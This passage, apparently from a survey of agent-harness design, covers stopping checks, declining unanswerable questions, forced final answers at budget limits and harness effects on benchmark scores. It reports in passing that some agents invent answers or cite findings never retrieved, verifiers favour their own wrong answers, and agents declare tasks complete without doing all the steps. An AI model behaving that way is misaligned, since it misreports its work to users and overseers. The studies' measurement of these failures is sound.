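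Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, built a check that ends a search once the agent has found evidence for every step of the reasoning. Before the search starts, a model lists the facts that the question requires. If the question is where the founder of Halvorsen Instruments was born, the list has two entries, the founder's identity and his birthplace. After each search, a small verifier model compares the new sentences with each entry and reports a match, a partial match or no match. In outline:

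```
facts = list_needed_facts(question)
repeat at most 8 times:
    sentences = agent.search()
    for each fact in facts:
        best[fact] = best of (best[fact], verifier(fact, sentences))
    if every fact has a full match:
        stop and answer
```

A sentence that names Nils Halvorsen as the founder wouldn't end the search, because his birthplace would still be missing. If the check fails, the agent continues and receives no message about what is missing.

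The verifier is a version of Qwen2.5-3B that Roh and Han trained on 9,626 examples from HotpotQA. They tested it with an agent built on the same 3B model, using 1,000 questions from each of three sets. Each question came with a small pool of paragraphs that included the necessary evidence. On 78–88% of questions, the agent without the verifier searched until its budget ran out.

The table shows the effect of the check with two kinds of fact list. A model wrote one from the question alone. The other came from the benchmark's notes on the supporting facts, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

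| Question set | Accuracy without the check | Model's list: accuracy | Model's list: searches | Benchmark's list: accuracy | Benchmark's list: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18% | +0.3 points | −17% | +1.5 points | −37% |
| HotpotQA | 31% | −0.1 points | −18% | −0.9 points | −45% |
| MuSiQue | 8% | −0.1 points | −2% | +0.3 points | −20% |

The check therefore reduced the number of searches with almost no loss of accuracy, though accuracy was low to begin with. On HotpotQA, the model's list cut the average time per question from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds. It also added about 6,500 tokens per question because the verifier processes many short prompts, but it processes them quickly enough that the total time still fell.

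A fixed limit of five searches per question did about as well as the check with the model's list. Accuracy on the three sets was 18.7%, 30.9% and 7.6% with the fixed limit, compared with 18.5%, 30.5% and 7.5% with the check and the list. The check used an average of 4.6, 4.7 and 5.4 searches. Its practical advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance that five is a good limit.

The check was more useful for an agent that stopped too early. A 7B agent almost always stopped on its own, but on 511 HotpotQA questions it stopped before the verifier had matched every fact. When Roh and Han made it continue on these questions, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Searching up to the limit of eight gave 31.1%, so most of the gain came from searching longer, and the check mainly identified the questions where a longer search was worthwhile. Across all questions, accuracy rose by 2.7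 to 8.2 points with the benchmark's lists and by 2.8 to 7.1 points with the model's lists.

The check was less useful when the agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small pool. The verifier matched every fact on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 67.6% for the small pool, and the check saved 4% of searches. Passing was still a sign of a better answer, since the agent answered 39.1% of the questions that passed correctly, compared with 10.9% overall. This test used the benchmark's lists of facts, and the check might work less well with lists a model writes itself.

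### Checking the answer against the tool log

HALT checks whether the evidence is there, not whether the answer follows from it. An agent could find both facts about the founder and still name the wrong town. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which ordinary code checks the answer itself. To end the run, the agent has to submit a certificate that states where each value came from and how the agent calculated it. For a firm's sales in one quarter, it might look like this, in simplified form:

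```
{"slot": "q1_sales", "value": 450,
 "evidence": ["call_3", "call_4", "call_5"],
 "transform": "sum"}
```

The harness keeps a log of every tool result. Its code checks that the three calls are in the log and succeeded, that they concern the right firm and months, and that the task allows a sum. It then adds up the three figures itself and compares the total with 450. If any check fails, the code returns the reasons and the run continues. The required fields and permitted calculations come from a set of rules that the agent can't change.

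Liu tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented database tasks. Half the runs started with complete evidence and half with missing or faulty evidence. The agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls. The table compares Liu's method with a model that judged the full log and with an existing agent project's controller, which accepts many answers through simple shortcuts.

| Check | Unsupported answers accepted, out of 66 incomplete starts | Complete starts wrongly refused, out of 66 | Supported answers, out of 132 runs | Decisions per run |
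|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Model that reads the full log | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The zero in the first column is close to guaranteed, because the code enforces the same rules that define a supported answer. Liu's method produced only five more supported answers than the controller, so most of the 40 unsupported answers did not turn into supported ones. Of the method's 66 runs with incomplete evidence, 31 ended with a supported answer and 35 with no accepted answer. The method used 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

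The method works best for values that code can recompute. The Halvorsen history page is prose, so another program would first have to turn its sentences into labelled fields. If that program labelled 1934 as the founding year, the certificate would be valid but the answer might still be wrong. Liu acknowledges that a certificate shows only that the log supports the answer, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is true.

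*Harness-Search* (2026) uses a second model to check evidence in prose. When the agent proposes to stop, this model tries to write an answer from the evidence collected so far. If the evidence is complete and consistent and supports the answer, the run ends. Otherwise, the model names what is missing, and the agent must redirect its search to find it in the next turn. However, a model may misjudge the evidence. In Liu's test, the model that read the full log accepted 18 unsupported answers and refused to end 21 runs that already had all the evidence they needed.

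A specific objection seems to help more than a general one. Liang and colleagues resumed failed runs of the Kimi-K2.6 model from the point where an auditing model had located the mistake. Instructions that addressed the specific mistake led to a correct answer in 17.4% of runs. A general request to reconsider, sent at the same point, did so in 5.6%, less than the 9.4% from starting again. The auditing model knew that every run had failed, so these figures don't show how well the method would work in a harness that has to find the failures first.

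### Declining to answer

When the evidence doesn't exist, an agent should be able to end its run by saying so, but access to a search tool can make it less likely to do this. In their study of over-searching, Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, but correct refusals on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. A combined measure of the tokens and searches used per correct response doubled.

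Models often answer questions that have no answer, partly because people rarely write about what nobody knows. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up 13–22% of what the searches returned. The models declined 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents were of this kind, but 16–20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. In a test of six models, telling them that they could decline raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

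Questions with several steps are harder still, because the flaw may be in an intermediate step. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 such questions, each with a false premise, an unknowable fact or missing context. The best model declined for the right reason on 42.9% of them. Depending on the model, adding search overturned 20–67% of the correct refusals it had given without search, and corrected only 4–17% of its other responses. When the models declined, they usually gave the right reason. Otherwise they mostly invented an answer or used up their eight searches, in proportions that varied between models. The prompts didn't mention that declining was allowed, which may have lowered the scores.

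The search tool can also provide the missing signal. A typical tool returns its closest matches even if nothing in its index answers the query, so a failed search looks like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, changed this for questions whose supporting articles they had removed from the index. In place of irrelevant passages, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Another version added that the agent could try a different query or answer "unknown". The table shows how often each agent declined on 300 HotpotQA questions with the articles removed:

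| Agent | Ordinary results | Ordinary results, with an instruction in the system prompt | Message from the tool | Message that suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 18% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 47% | 80% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2% | 20% | 5% | 7% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 1% | 4% |

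The message worked very well for the Qwen models and Haiku, though Haiku declined to answer only 34% of a second set of questions unless the message suggested "unknown". It hardly affected Search-R1, Sonnet or Opus. Search-R1, whose training had rewarded only exact answers, often reported findings that had never appeared in its context. Sonnet and Opus answered from memory, and across both question sets they were right 39% of the time without any supporting passage. For these two, an instruction in the system prompt worked better than a message from the tool, but they still answered most of the questions.

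An answer from memory can be correct even if no tool result supports it. Liu's method would reject such an answer, while a user who only wants a good guess might be glad to have it. Before choosing a check, the developer therefore has to decide whether the agent may rely on memory.

The tool in this experiment had information on which questions had no answer in the index, which a real tool would have to estimate. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a simple detector based on the search engine's relevance scores, set to interfere with few answerable questions. It only raised Qwen3-8B's rate of declining on HotpotQA from 12% to 26%. A language model that judged the passages was much better at recognising failed searches, but it also refused on 36% of the answerable questions, and an agent that follows the tool loses the answer each time.

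### When the check is wrong

A verifier can make the same mistake as the agent. A model that mistakes the 1934 registration for the founding date may misread the page again when it reviews its own answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as verifiers of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it as when another model had. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

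Repeating a check helps only if its mistakes are independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats each wrong answer as having its own probability α of passing one check. The chance that a wrong answer passes k checks is the average of α^k over all the agent's wrong answers. In both lines below, a single check passes 20% of wrong answers. In the first, every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing. In the second, the verifier always passes one wrong answer in ten and passes each of the others 11.1% of the time.

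```
same chance for every error:  0.2^3                      = 0.8%
shared blind spot:            0.1 × 1^3 + 0.9 × 0.111^3  = 10.1%
```

Three checks almost eliminate wrong answers in the first case but only halve them in the second. Developers should therefore test a verifier on their own agent's wrong answers, since errors invented for the test may be easier to catch.

Asking an agent to review its own work has similar limits. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that carry out tasks on a command line checked their finished work 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right in 92.7% of cases. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found.

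Checks written in code don't misread pages, but they can have gaps. *Bounded Loops* (2026) found 47 cases in which a check passed because what it was meant to examine was missing. For example, a check that the agent opened every source it cites will pass an answer that cites none. The paper also warns that developers tend to document where their checks are too lenient and overlook where they are too strict.

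HALT's verifier can be both too lenient and too strict. When Roh and Han replaced each question's list of facts with one from another question, the check ended 19.6% of HotpotQA runs, although it should have ended almost none. On MuSiQue, it was far too strict with the model's own lists. Of 723 runs that had to continue until every fact matched, only 14 met the condition, and the others could have continued indefinitely without the limit of eight searches. Accuracy still rose by 3.6 points across all MuSiQue questions, more than those 14 runs could account for, so most of the gain must have come from the extra searching.

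A strict check therefore needs another way for the run to end. One is the rule from *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, which ends the search after five useless results. The harness can also stop when its objections no longer lead to new evidence:

```
when the agent proposes to stop:
    if the answer is "not found":
        accept it if the log shows several different searches
    else:
        objections = check(answer, tool_log)
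        if there are none:
            accept the answer
        else if they are the same as last time and nothing new was found:
            end the run as "unsupported" and attach the answer
        else:
            return the objections and continue
```

Attaching the unsupported answer keeps it available without presenting it as verified. When the search tool reported no results, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 43% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from memory and up to 47% incorrectly. A person who can quickly check such an answer may want to see it, but a program that acts on it automatically should treat the run as a failure.

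## When the budget runs out before there is an answer

An agent that keeps failing an evidence check, or never tries to answer, eventually reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. Some toolkits then return an error or raise an exception, and the caller gets no answer. A harness can instead try to save the work already done by forcing a final answer. It can take the tools away and ask the model once more, or it can write the opening words of the model's reply so that only an answer fits after them.

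This helps only if an answer is all the user wants. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, gave GPT-4.1 30 retail tasks and 30 tasks with customer records, with limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. These limits caused five of the 11 failures in retail and five of the six with customer records. The retail agent had to return or exchange orders, which it couldn't do without its tools. To waste less of the budget, Song and colleagues instead made some tools return the likely next result along with the requested one. Three of the five tasks that had failed because of the limits in each group then succeeded.

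### Ending without an answer

Reporting a failure is the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) had a language model judge whether coding agents used notes from a memory system. Ordinary code checks that the judge has read the evidence it cites. If the judge can't produce an acceptable answer within its limits, the harness records an error and leaves the case out of the statistics, where an invented rating would have gone unnoticed. Leaving cases out can also distort the results, for example if the judge fails mostly on long runs, so readers also need to see the number of errors.

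The judge can also submit a partial answer. If it hasn't read everything a rating depends on, it must mark that rating "undetermined", but it can still submit the others. A search agent could mark a field the same way if it had no time to look it up.

### Asking once more without tools

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to answer when its budget runs out. The benchmark has 300 questions about the records of 761 simulated devices in a power system. In one type of question, the agent has to find an inspection report, pick the reading that deviates most from its normal value, and calculate its mean and maximum over the next 72 hours. The agent has four tools for finding and reading files, and Python for calculations. After 50 tool calls or 300 seconds, the harness disables all five tools and prompts the model to return its best answer immediately, as JSON that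 fits the schema, using only the evidence it has collected.

The harness allows one format correction, but only before it disables the tools. Suppose an agent has all the right numbers but puts a code fence around the object, which PowerBench counts as a format error. What happens next depends on when the agent answers:

| | The agent answers after 200 seconds | Time runs out first |
|---|---|---|
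| First step | the agent returns the fenced object | the harness disables the tools and demands an answer |
| Second step | the harness sends the error and the schema | the agent returns the fenced object |
| Third step | the agent returns the object without the fence | the run ends with a format error |
| Score | correct | wrong, with possible credit for single fields |

The time limit mattered most on the 150 questions that compare three to five devices. Converted from percentages into numbers of runs, the results for four models were:

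| Model | Ran out of time | Valid final object | Correct in every field | Needed evidence read | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 150 | 73 | 81% | 234 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 85 | 1 | 59% | 490 s |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 106 | 80 | 3 | 43% | 312 s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | 145 | 0 | 7% | 350 s |

DeepSeek stayed within the time limit in only 14 runs, and 65 of its runs produced no valid object, so at least 51 of those failures came after the limit, when the harness no longer allows a correction. Allowing one correction might have repaired many of them, since most models in Verma's study fixed nearly all their format errors with a single retry. But it would probably have added few correct answers, because only one of DeepSeek's 85 valid objects was right in every field.

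Qwen, by contrast, ended at least 122 of its 127 timed-out runs with a valid object, but none of those objects was correct. More than half of its tool calls had failed, so it had read very little of the evidence when the harness required an answer.

Disabling every tool also disables Python. An agent that has loaded the readings but not processed them then has to do the arithmetic in its reply, and PowerBench typically tolerates an error of only 0.0001. A harness could block the search tools at the limit and still allow one or two calculations. That might help a model like DeepSeek, which had read more than half of the evidence, but not one like Qwen.

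### Beginning the reply for the model

A model that is told to answer may reply that it will search again. The harness can make this less likely by writing the first words of the reply itself, such as the tag that opens an answer, because a language model continues whatever text it receives.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, used this method to get answers from runs that had ended without one. They were comparing ways of searching and reading web pages, with a limit of 100 steps per question. Some agents were still calling tools when they reached the limit, so there was no answer to score. They replayed the saved conversations, began the model's next reply with an opening answer tag and let the model complete it. This recovered an answer in about 93% of the runs they tried it on.

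That figure counts both right and wrong answers. An empty run scores zero, so recovering an answer can raise a system's accuracy but can't lower it, and systems that often fail to finish gain the most. Suppose system A gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and leaves 200 unanswered, while system B gets 420 right and leaves 50 unanswered. If recovery works in 93% of the empty runs and a fifth of the recovered answers are right, A gains 37 correct answers and B gains nine. A then leads 437 to 429, but it has also added 149 wrong answers. If researchers apply recovery only to B, B's lead grows from 20 to 29.

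Wang, Chen and colleagues used recovery for every system on their hardest question set. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, they used it for the baselines that read whole pages but not for their own method, Sieve, and they acknowledge that this limits the comparison. Any recovered answers in those scores would have helped the baselines, so this difference probably doesn't explain why Sieve did better.

The agent in *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches for text and images, and during training it often filled its context window of 128,000 tokens before it had answered. The researchers doubled the window to 262,144 tokens and had the harness begin the final reply for the model when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain. The text supplied by the harness contains a completed thought, which ends "I will answer the original question now using the evidence already collected", and the tag that opens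 the final answer. The model had already practised with this tag, because the researchers had put it around the answers in its training examples.

The harness had to begin the reply in 34.1% of the logged training runs, and another 1.0% ended without room for an answer. The training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise long searches, so it does little to teach the model to stop before the harness has to begin the reply. Between the first and last ten updates, the model's average number of tool calls rose from 143 to 175, while the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.60. Lee and Brumley's warning about training with nudges may apply here too, since the model could come to depend on the harness to begin its reply.

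Both teams ran open models on their own servers, but a commercial service may not let developers write the start of the model's reply. The closest substitute is then to disable the tools and use constrained decoding to enforce the answer's schema.

An agent that explores several routes at once also needs a rule for choosing which route's history to answer from. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has the model score each partial search after every step. If the agent has used all its tool calls or nearly all its tokens and no route has led to an answer, the harness makes the model answer from the highest-scoring route. This keeps evidence from dead ends out of the final request, but it relies on the model to recognise its best route.

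### Reserving room for an answer and a correction

Wang, Chen and colleagues could recover answers afterwards because their agents had run out of steps but usually still had room in the context window. On the hardest questions, runs with Sieve used an average of about 46,000 tokens in a 131,072-token window. If the window is full, the harness can't add even a one-line request, and the model has no space to reply. The harness would first have to delete or summarise part of the history, which could remove the evidence for the answer.

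The reserve also has to allow for the size of the last search step. Partway through their experiments, the same researchers began requiring an answer once a run had used 90% of its window. This leaves about 13,100 tokens, but a single page can take up 12,000. An agent just below the threshold could open one more page and have only about 1,100 tokens left.

Suppose the Halvorsen agent has a context window of 100,000 tokens. The harness should leave room for a final answer, one correction and the largest turn that could come before them:

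```
request for a final answer             200
final answer, including reasoning    1,500
validation error                       300
corrected answer                     1,500
reserve                              3,500

longest response with a tool call    1,000
longest page                        12,000
largest possible search turn        13,000

search again only if 3,500 + 13,000 = 16,500 tokens are free
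```

When the history reaches 83,000 tokens, 17,000 are free, so the agent can open another page and still have at least 4,000 left. At 84,000, a full page would leave only 3,000, which is enough for an answer but not for a correction. The harness can end the search there, or let the agent open the page but truncate the text after 11,500 tokens.

A budget for total tokens needs a much larger reserve, because every request sends the whole history again. With a history of 96,500 tokens, the final request and one correction would use about 198,000 tokens. Many providers charge less for repeated text, so the cost may not rise as steeply as the token count.

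An agent also needs time in reserve for its final answer. PowerBench stops the search after 300 seconds, but DeepSeek's runs on the multi-device questions took 490 seconds on average because the final answer comes after the limit. A developer who promises users a result within five minutes would have to end the search much earlier.

### How far to trust a forced answer

The accuracy of a forced answer depends on what the model already knows and what it has found. After the harness ended Claude Haiku 4.5's useless searches on HotpotQA, the model answered 40% of those questions correctly from memory, but memory can't supply readings from PowerBench's simulated devices. On PowerBench's multi-device questions, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen ran out of time 369 times, and at most four of the resulting answers were correct in every field. But these models also got at most four of their other 81 runs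 right, so the questions may have been too hard for them even with more time. Based on the totals, anywhere from 0 to 27 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 timed-out answers could have been correct.

In another test, Wang, Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 60 of the multi-device questions, varying how many devices' records it could search. With 200 devices, it ran out of time on 25 questions and got 19 right. With all 761, which should have been no easier, it ran out of time on 13 and got 30 right. It had read a similar share of the needed evidence both times, so running out of time may have reduced the number it got right. However, the 761-device runs came from an earlier batch, possibly with a slightly different version of the model.

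Comparing forced answers with voluntary ones can be misleading, because agents run out of budget more often on hard questions. Developers can make a fairer comparison by taking saved runs in which the agent answered on its own, cutting each history off halfway and forcing an answer there. They can then compare that answer with the agent's original one. Since the question is the same, the difference shows how much stopping early hurts accuracy.

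These replays can also test whether the model's stated confidence is reliable. Li, Deng and colleagues ask the model how much its latest step added, rather than how good its work is overall, because models tend to be overconfident. If forced answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right only 35% of the time, a program shouldn't use that confidence to decide which ones to accept. The same applies if the developer hasn't run such a test.

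The harness should label forced answers itself, because it has a record of why the run ended and the model might not mention it. PowerBench records whether a run reached a limit separately from whether its answer was correct. For the Halvorsen agent, a labelled result could look like this:

```
{"ended_by": "time limit",
 "answer_type": "forced",
 "schema_valid": true,
 "evidence_check": "incomplete",
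 "result": {"status": "found",
            "year": 1921,
            "source": "Halvorsen Instruments, company history page"}}
```

The model writes only the `result` object, and the harness adds the rest. The schema for `result` should still allow "not found". A program that receives a forced answer can send it to a person to check or repeat the run with a larger budget. If a user sees the answer directly, a note such as "best answer when time ran out; sources not fully checked" should appear next to it.

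Answers recovered after a run need a separate label, such as "recovered". Wang, Chen and colleagues stored theirs separately from the original results, so anyone with the data can calculate scores with and without them.

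## The same model scored under different loop rules

Forced answers and nudges can both raise a model's benchmark score, and nudges did so for some models on ExploitBench. Most agent benchmarks come with their own harness, so a published score depends on the harness's rules as well as the model.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into a common harness. It kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria, limited agents to 20 steps, and compared the results with the originally published scores.

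### Scores that moved in both directions

The table shows some of the larger changes. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, the agent works in customer service and talks to a simulated customer.

| Test | Model | Original harness | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 44.0% |
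| τ-bench, airline | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

On the retail tasks, a change of harness moved GPT-3.5 Turbo from far behind GPT-4o to far ahead of it. Both models are old, but the result shows that the harness can reverse a ranking.

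Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the 26.6-point gain on the database tasks to fewer parsing failures. The original harness parsed actions that the model wrote as text, while the common harness uses structured tool calls. The original score therefore partly measured whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could follow a text format.

The retail reversal is harder to explain. After reading some of the runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer responses delayed its tool calls or broke the format. But GPT-4o gained almost nine points on the airline tasks in the same harness, so long responses can't fully explain the retail drop. The simulated customer also runs in the common harness, and the original scores are published figures, not new runs. The 32.5-point drop may therefore include effects unrelated to GPT-4o's own loop.

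Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models, all from 2025, whose strengths differed widely between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the best database score, 74.3%, but completed only 35.1% of the τ²-bench telecom tasks, compared with 79.9% for GPT-5 mini and 85.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of these models' results have no original score to compare with, but the failure labels suggest that loop rules still mattered. Parsing failures made up 37.8% of DeepSeek's labels, and the step limit another 24.5%. For GPT-5 mini, the step limit accounted for 32.4%. A language model assigned these labels and could give a run more than one, so the shares are approximate. It is also unknown how many of these runs would have succeeded with more steps or a more forgiving parser.

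### Task 61: "I do not know" or Sarah Creasey

Web-search task 61 in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one of the seven benchmarks, asks who was headmistress of a particular school as of April 2025. To identify the school, the agent has to find the team with the most Olympic titles in women's football, then its head coach, Emma Hayes, and then where she went to school. The answer is Sarah Creasey.

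Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task in both harnesses, with the same search tools and the live web. The first three searches were identical. In the BFCL harness, the model then answered "I do not know", although its latest result mentioned Hayes and 17 of its 20 steps were left. In the common harness, it carried on and found the answer. Four features of the harness differed:

| Feature | BFCL harness | Common harness |
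|---|---|---|
| Instructions | three sentences about the answer format | about 120 lines, with a worked example of repeated searching, and separate planning prompts |
| After a failed action | no specific instruction to retry | the error, with advice to try a different approach after several retries |
| Admitting failure | a ready-made "I do not know" answer | no ready-made answer |
| Ending rule | any response without a tool call ends the run | only a valid `final_answer` call ends the run |

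The first run stopped where it did because of the ending rule. When the model wrote "I do not know" as plain text, the BFCL harness accepted it as final. The common harness would have treated the same text as an incomplete step and prompted the model to continue.

The ending rule may not have produced the correct answer in the other run, which took only five steps. Three were the shared searches, at least one was a follow-up search about the school, and the last was the `final_answer` call, so there was no step in which the harness could have rejected a plain-text answer. If the rule helped here, it was probably because the instructions told the model how to finish. In a second version of the test, the search tool returned no text extracts and the run took eight steps. The harness could have rejected an answer in that run, but Zhu and colleagues don't describe a rejection.

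The `final_answer` rule doesn't stop an agent from giving up either. On task 59, an agent in the common harness used that call to report that it couldn't find the information. The rule controls only how an agent reports failure. The ready-made "I do not know" and the lack of a search example could each explain the early stop in the BFCL harness just as well.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the four features. A better test would start with the BFCL harness, change one feature at a time, and run each version several times because live search results vary. If the model still gave up when it had to use `final_answer`, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

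Persistence can also lead an agent to give a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Task 1 asks for the richest billionaire from the country that produces the most expensive tea. In one run with the common harness, the agent couldn't open several Forbes pages, and at the 20-step limit it named Changpeng Zhao. The expected answer was Zhang Yiming. A wrong name and "I do not know" both score zero on the benchmark, but a user would probably prefer the second.

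### Newer models in complete harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The first harness was minimal, with no retries or checks. The second added retries after tool failures, shorter tool descriptions and a compressed history. The third also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

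| Model | Minimal | With retries | With retries and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model scored highest under each harness, and two models changed order in six of the nine possible comparisons between harnesses. Some of these changes could be chance, because the models were often within three points of each other and each score averages only two runs. The overall gains of 8.5 to 13 points are more convincing, since every model improved at both steps. However, other features changed at the same time, so the gains don't show the effect of retries alone.

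*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. It also reran the same model in the same harness to tell differences between harnesses from chance. The median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when the harness changed and when it stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

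These results may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents had only 50 steps, while Liu and Han's had 300. With more steps, a model has more chances to recover from an error without help from the harness.

The clearest exception in Liu and Han's study involved a loop rule. On 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with a response cut off at that limit, and 33 of them failed.

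Liu and Han then raised the length limit in OpenCode and ran 73 affected tasks twice under each limit. Successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. The gain is six or seven more solved tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set. The cut-off responses may therefore explain only part of the deficit, although raising the limit isn't the same as prompting the model to continue.

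With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, so it wasn't worse in general. The effect of the harness also varies between models in *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work with five harnesses. In one set-up, scores differed across the harnesses by only 3.5 points for Kimi K2.6 but by 15.4 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings from different harnesses agree. It estimates agreement at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though both estimates are uncertain. When agreement is as low as 0.15, a ranking from a single harness is weak evidence of how the models themselves compare.

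### The same rules for every model

Models can be compared more fairly if they all run in the same harness. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for *Claw-Eval*, which tests 14 models on 300 tasks. The harness has no prompt, code branch or retry rule specific to any model. The team avoided existing product harnesses because these have different retry rules and change with each release.

Shared rules can still suit some models better than others, so Ye and colleagues checked how often the harness rejected tool calls for not matching its schema. It rejected 3.3% of calls overall. The six lowest rates ranged from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three models from other companies had lower rates than either Claude model, so the schema doesn't seem to favour Claude.

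At a rejection rate of 3.3% per call, a run with 13 calls would have a 35% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.967^13) if rejections were independent. The real share of runs with a rejection is probably lower because rejections tend to cluster in the same runs, but how the harness handles them could still matter in a substantial share of runs.

Ye and colleagues also examined 648 cases in which a model failed the same general task in all three attempts. In 14.2% of them, the model declared the task complete without attempting all the required steps. A nudge might have helped some of these runs succeed. Another 17.6% failed because a call that matched the schema contained a wrong value, which neither a nudge nor a format retry would necessarily catch. The benchmark compares the models under one set of rules, so their ranking might be different under others.

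### How to count runs without an answer

Even when two evaluations use the same harness, their scores can differ if they treat unanswered runs differently. Suppose a developer runs the same model on 100 questions in two harnesses. Harness A ends the run at the first stop response. Harness B sends nudges and forces an answer at the limit. The counts are invented:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
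| Correct answers | 54 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 36 |
| No answer | 28 | 4 |
| Accuracy over all 100 runs | 54% | 60% |
| Accuracy over answered runs | 75% | 62.5% |

Dropping the unanswered runs raises harness A's accuracy from 54% to 75% and reverses the order of the two harnesses, although the number of correct answers stays the same. The higher figure measures how often the agent is right when it gives an answer, but it doesn't show how often the agent completes its task.

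Harness B produces six more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones. If a missing answer counts as zero, B is better only when a wrong answer does less than a third as much harm as a correct one does good. Readers can judge this for their own use if the evaluation reports the numbers of correct, wrong and missing answers.

Excluding a run is easier to justify if the test equipment failed. Liu and Han counted runs that reached a limit but excluded those lost to infrastructure faults. In one evaluation with Claude Code, two of the 45 tasks were lost this way, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 19 of the other 43, or 44%. The result for all 45 would have been between 42% and 47%, depending on how the two lost tasks would have ended. Reporting that range shows how much the exclusion could affect the result. A timeout caused by the agent's own slow search isn't an equipment failure and should stay in the total.

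### What an evaluation should report

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "harness card" describing the configuration, including budgets, error messages, retry rules and checks. For the rules in an agent loop, it should cover at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Ending rule | what ends a run, and whether "not found" is an accepted answer |
| Nudges | their wording, what triggers them and how many the harness may send |
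| Retries | the number at each layer, what the model learns from each, and whether the scorer provides feedback |
| Limits | turns and how they are counted, tokens, time and response length, and what happens when a run reaches a limit |
| Runs without an answer | the number for each cause, and whether they count as wrong |
| Repeated runs | the number per task, and how the evaluation combines them |

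The entry on retries matters because feedback from the scorer can turn a wrong answer into a correct one, as with extra attempts in Inspect. The last entry can also change a score considerably. On Ye and colleagues' general tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 91.3% of tasks, but all three times on only 75.2%. The first figure suits a user who can check several attempts and pick the best, while the second is more informative about an agent that gets only one attempt at each task and has to succeed every time.

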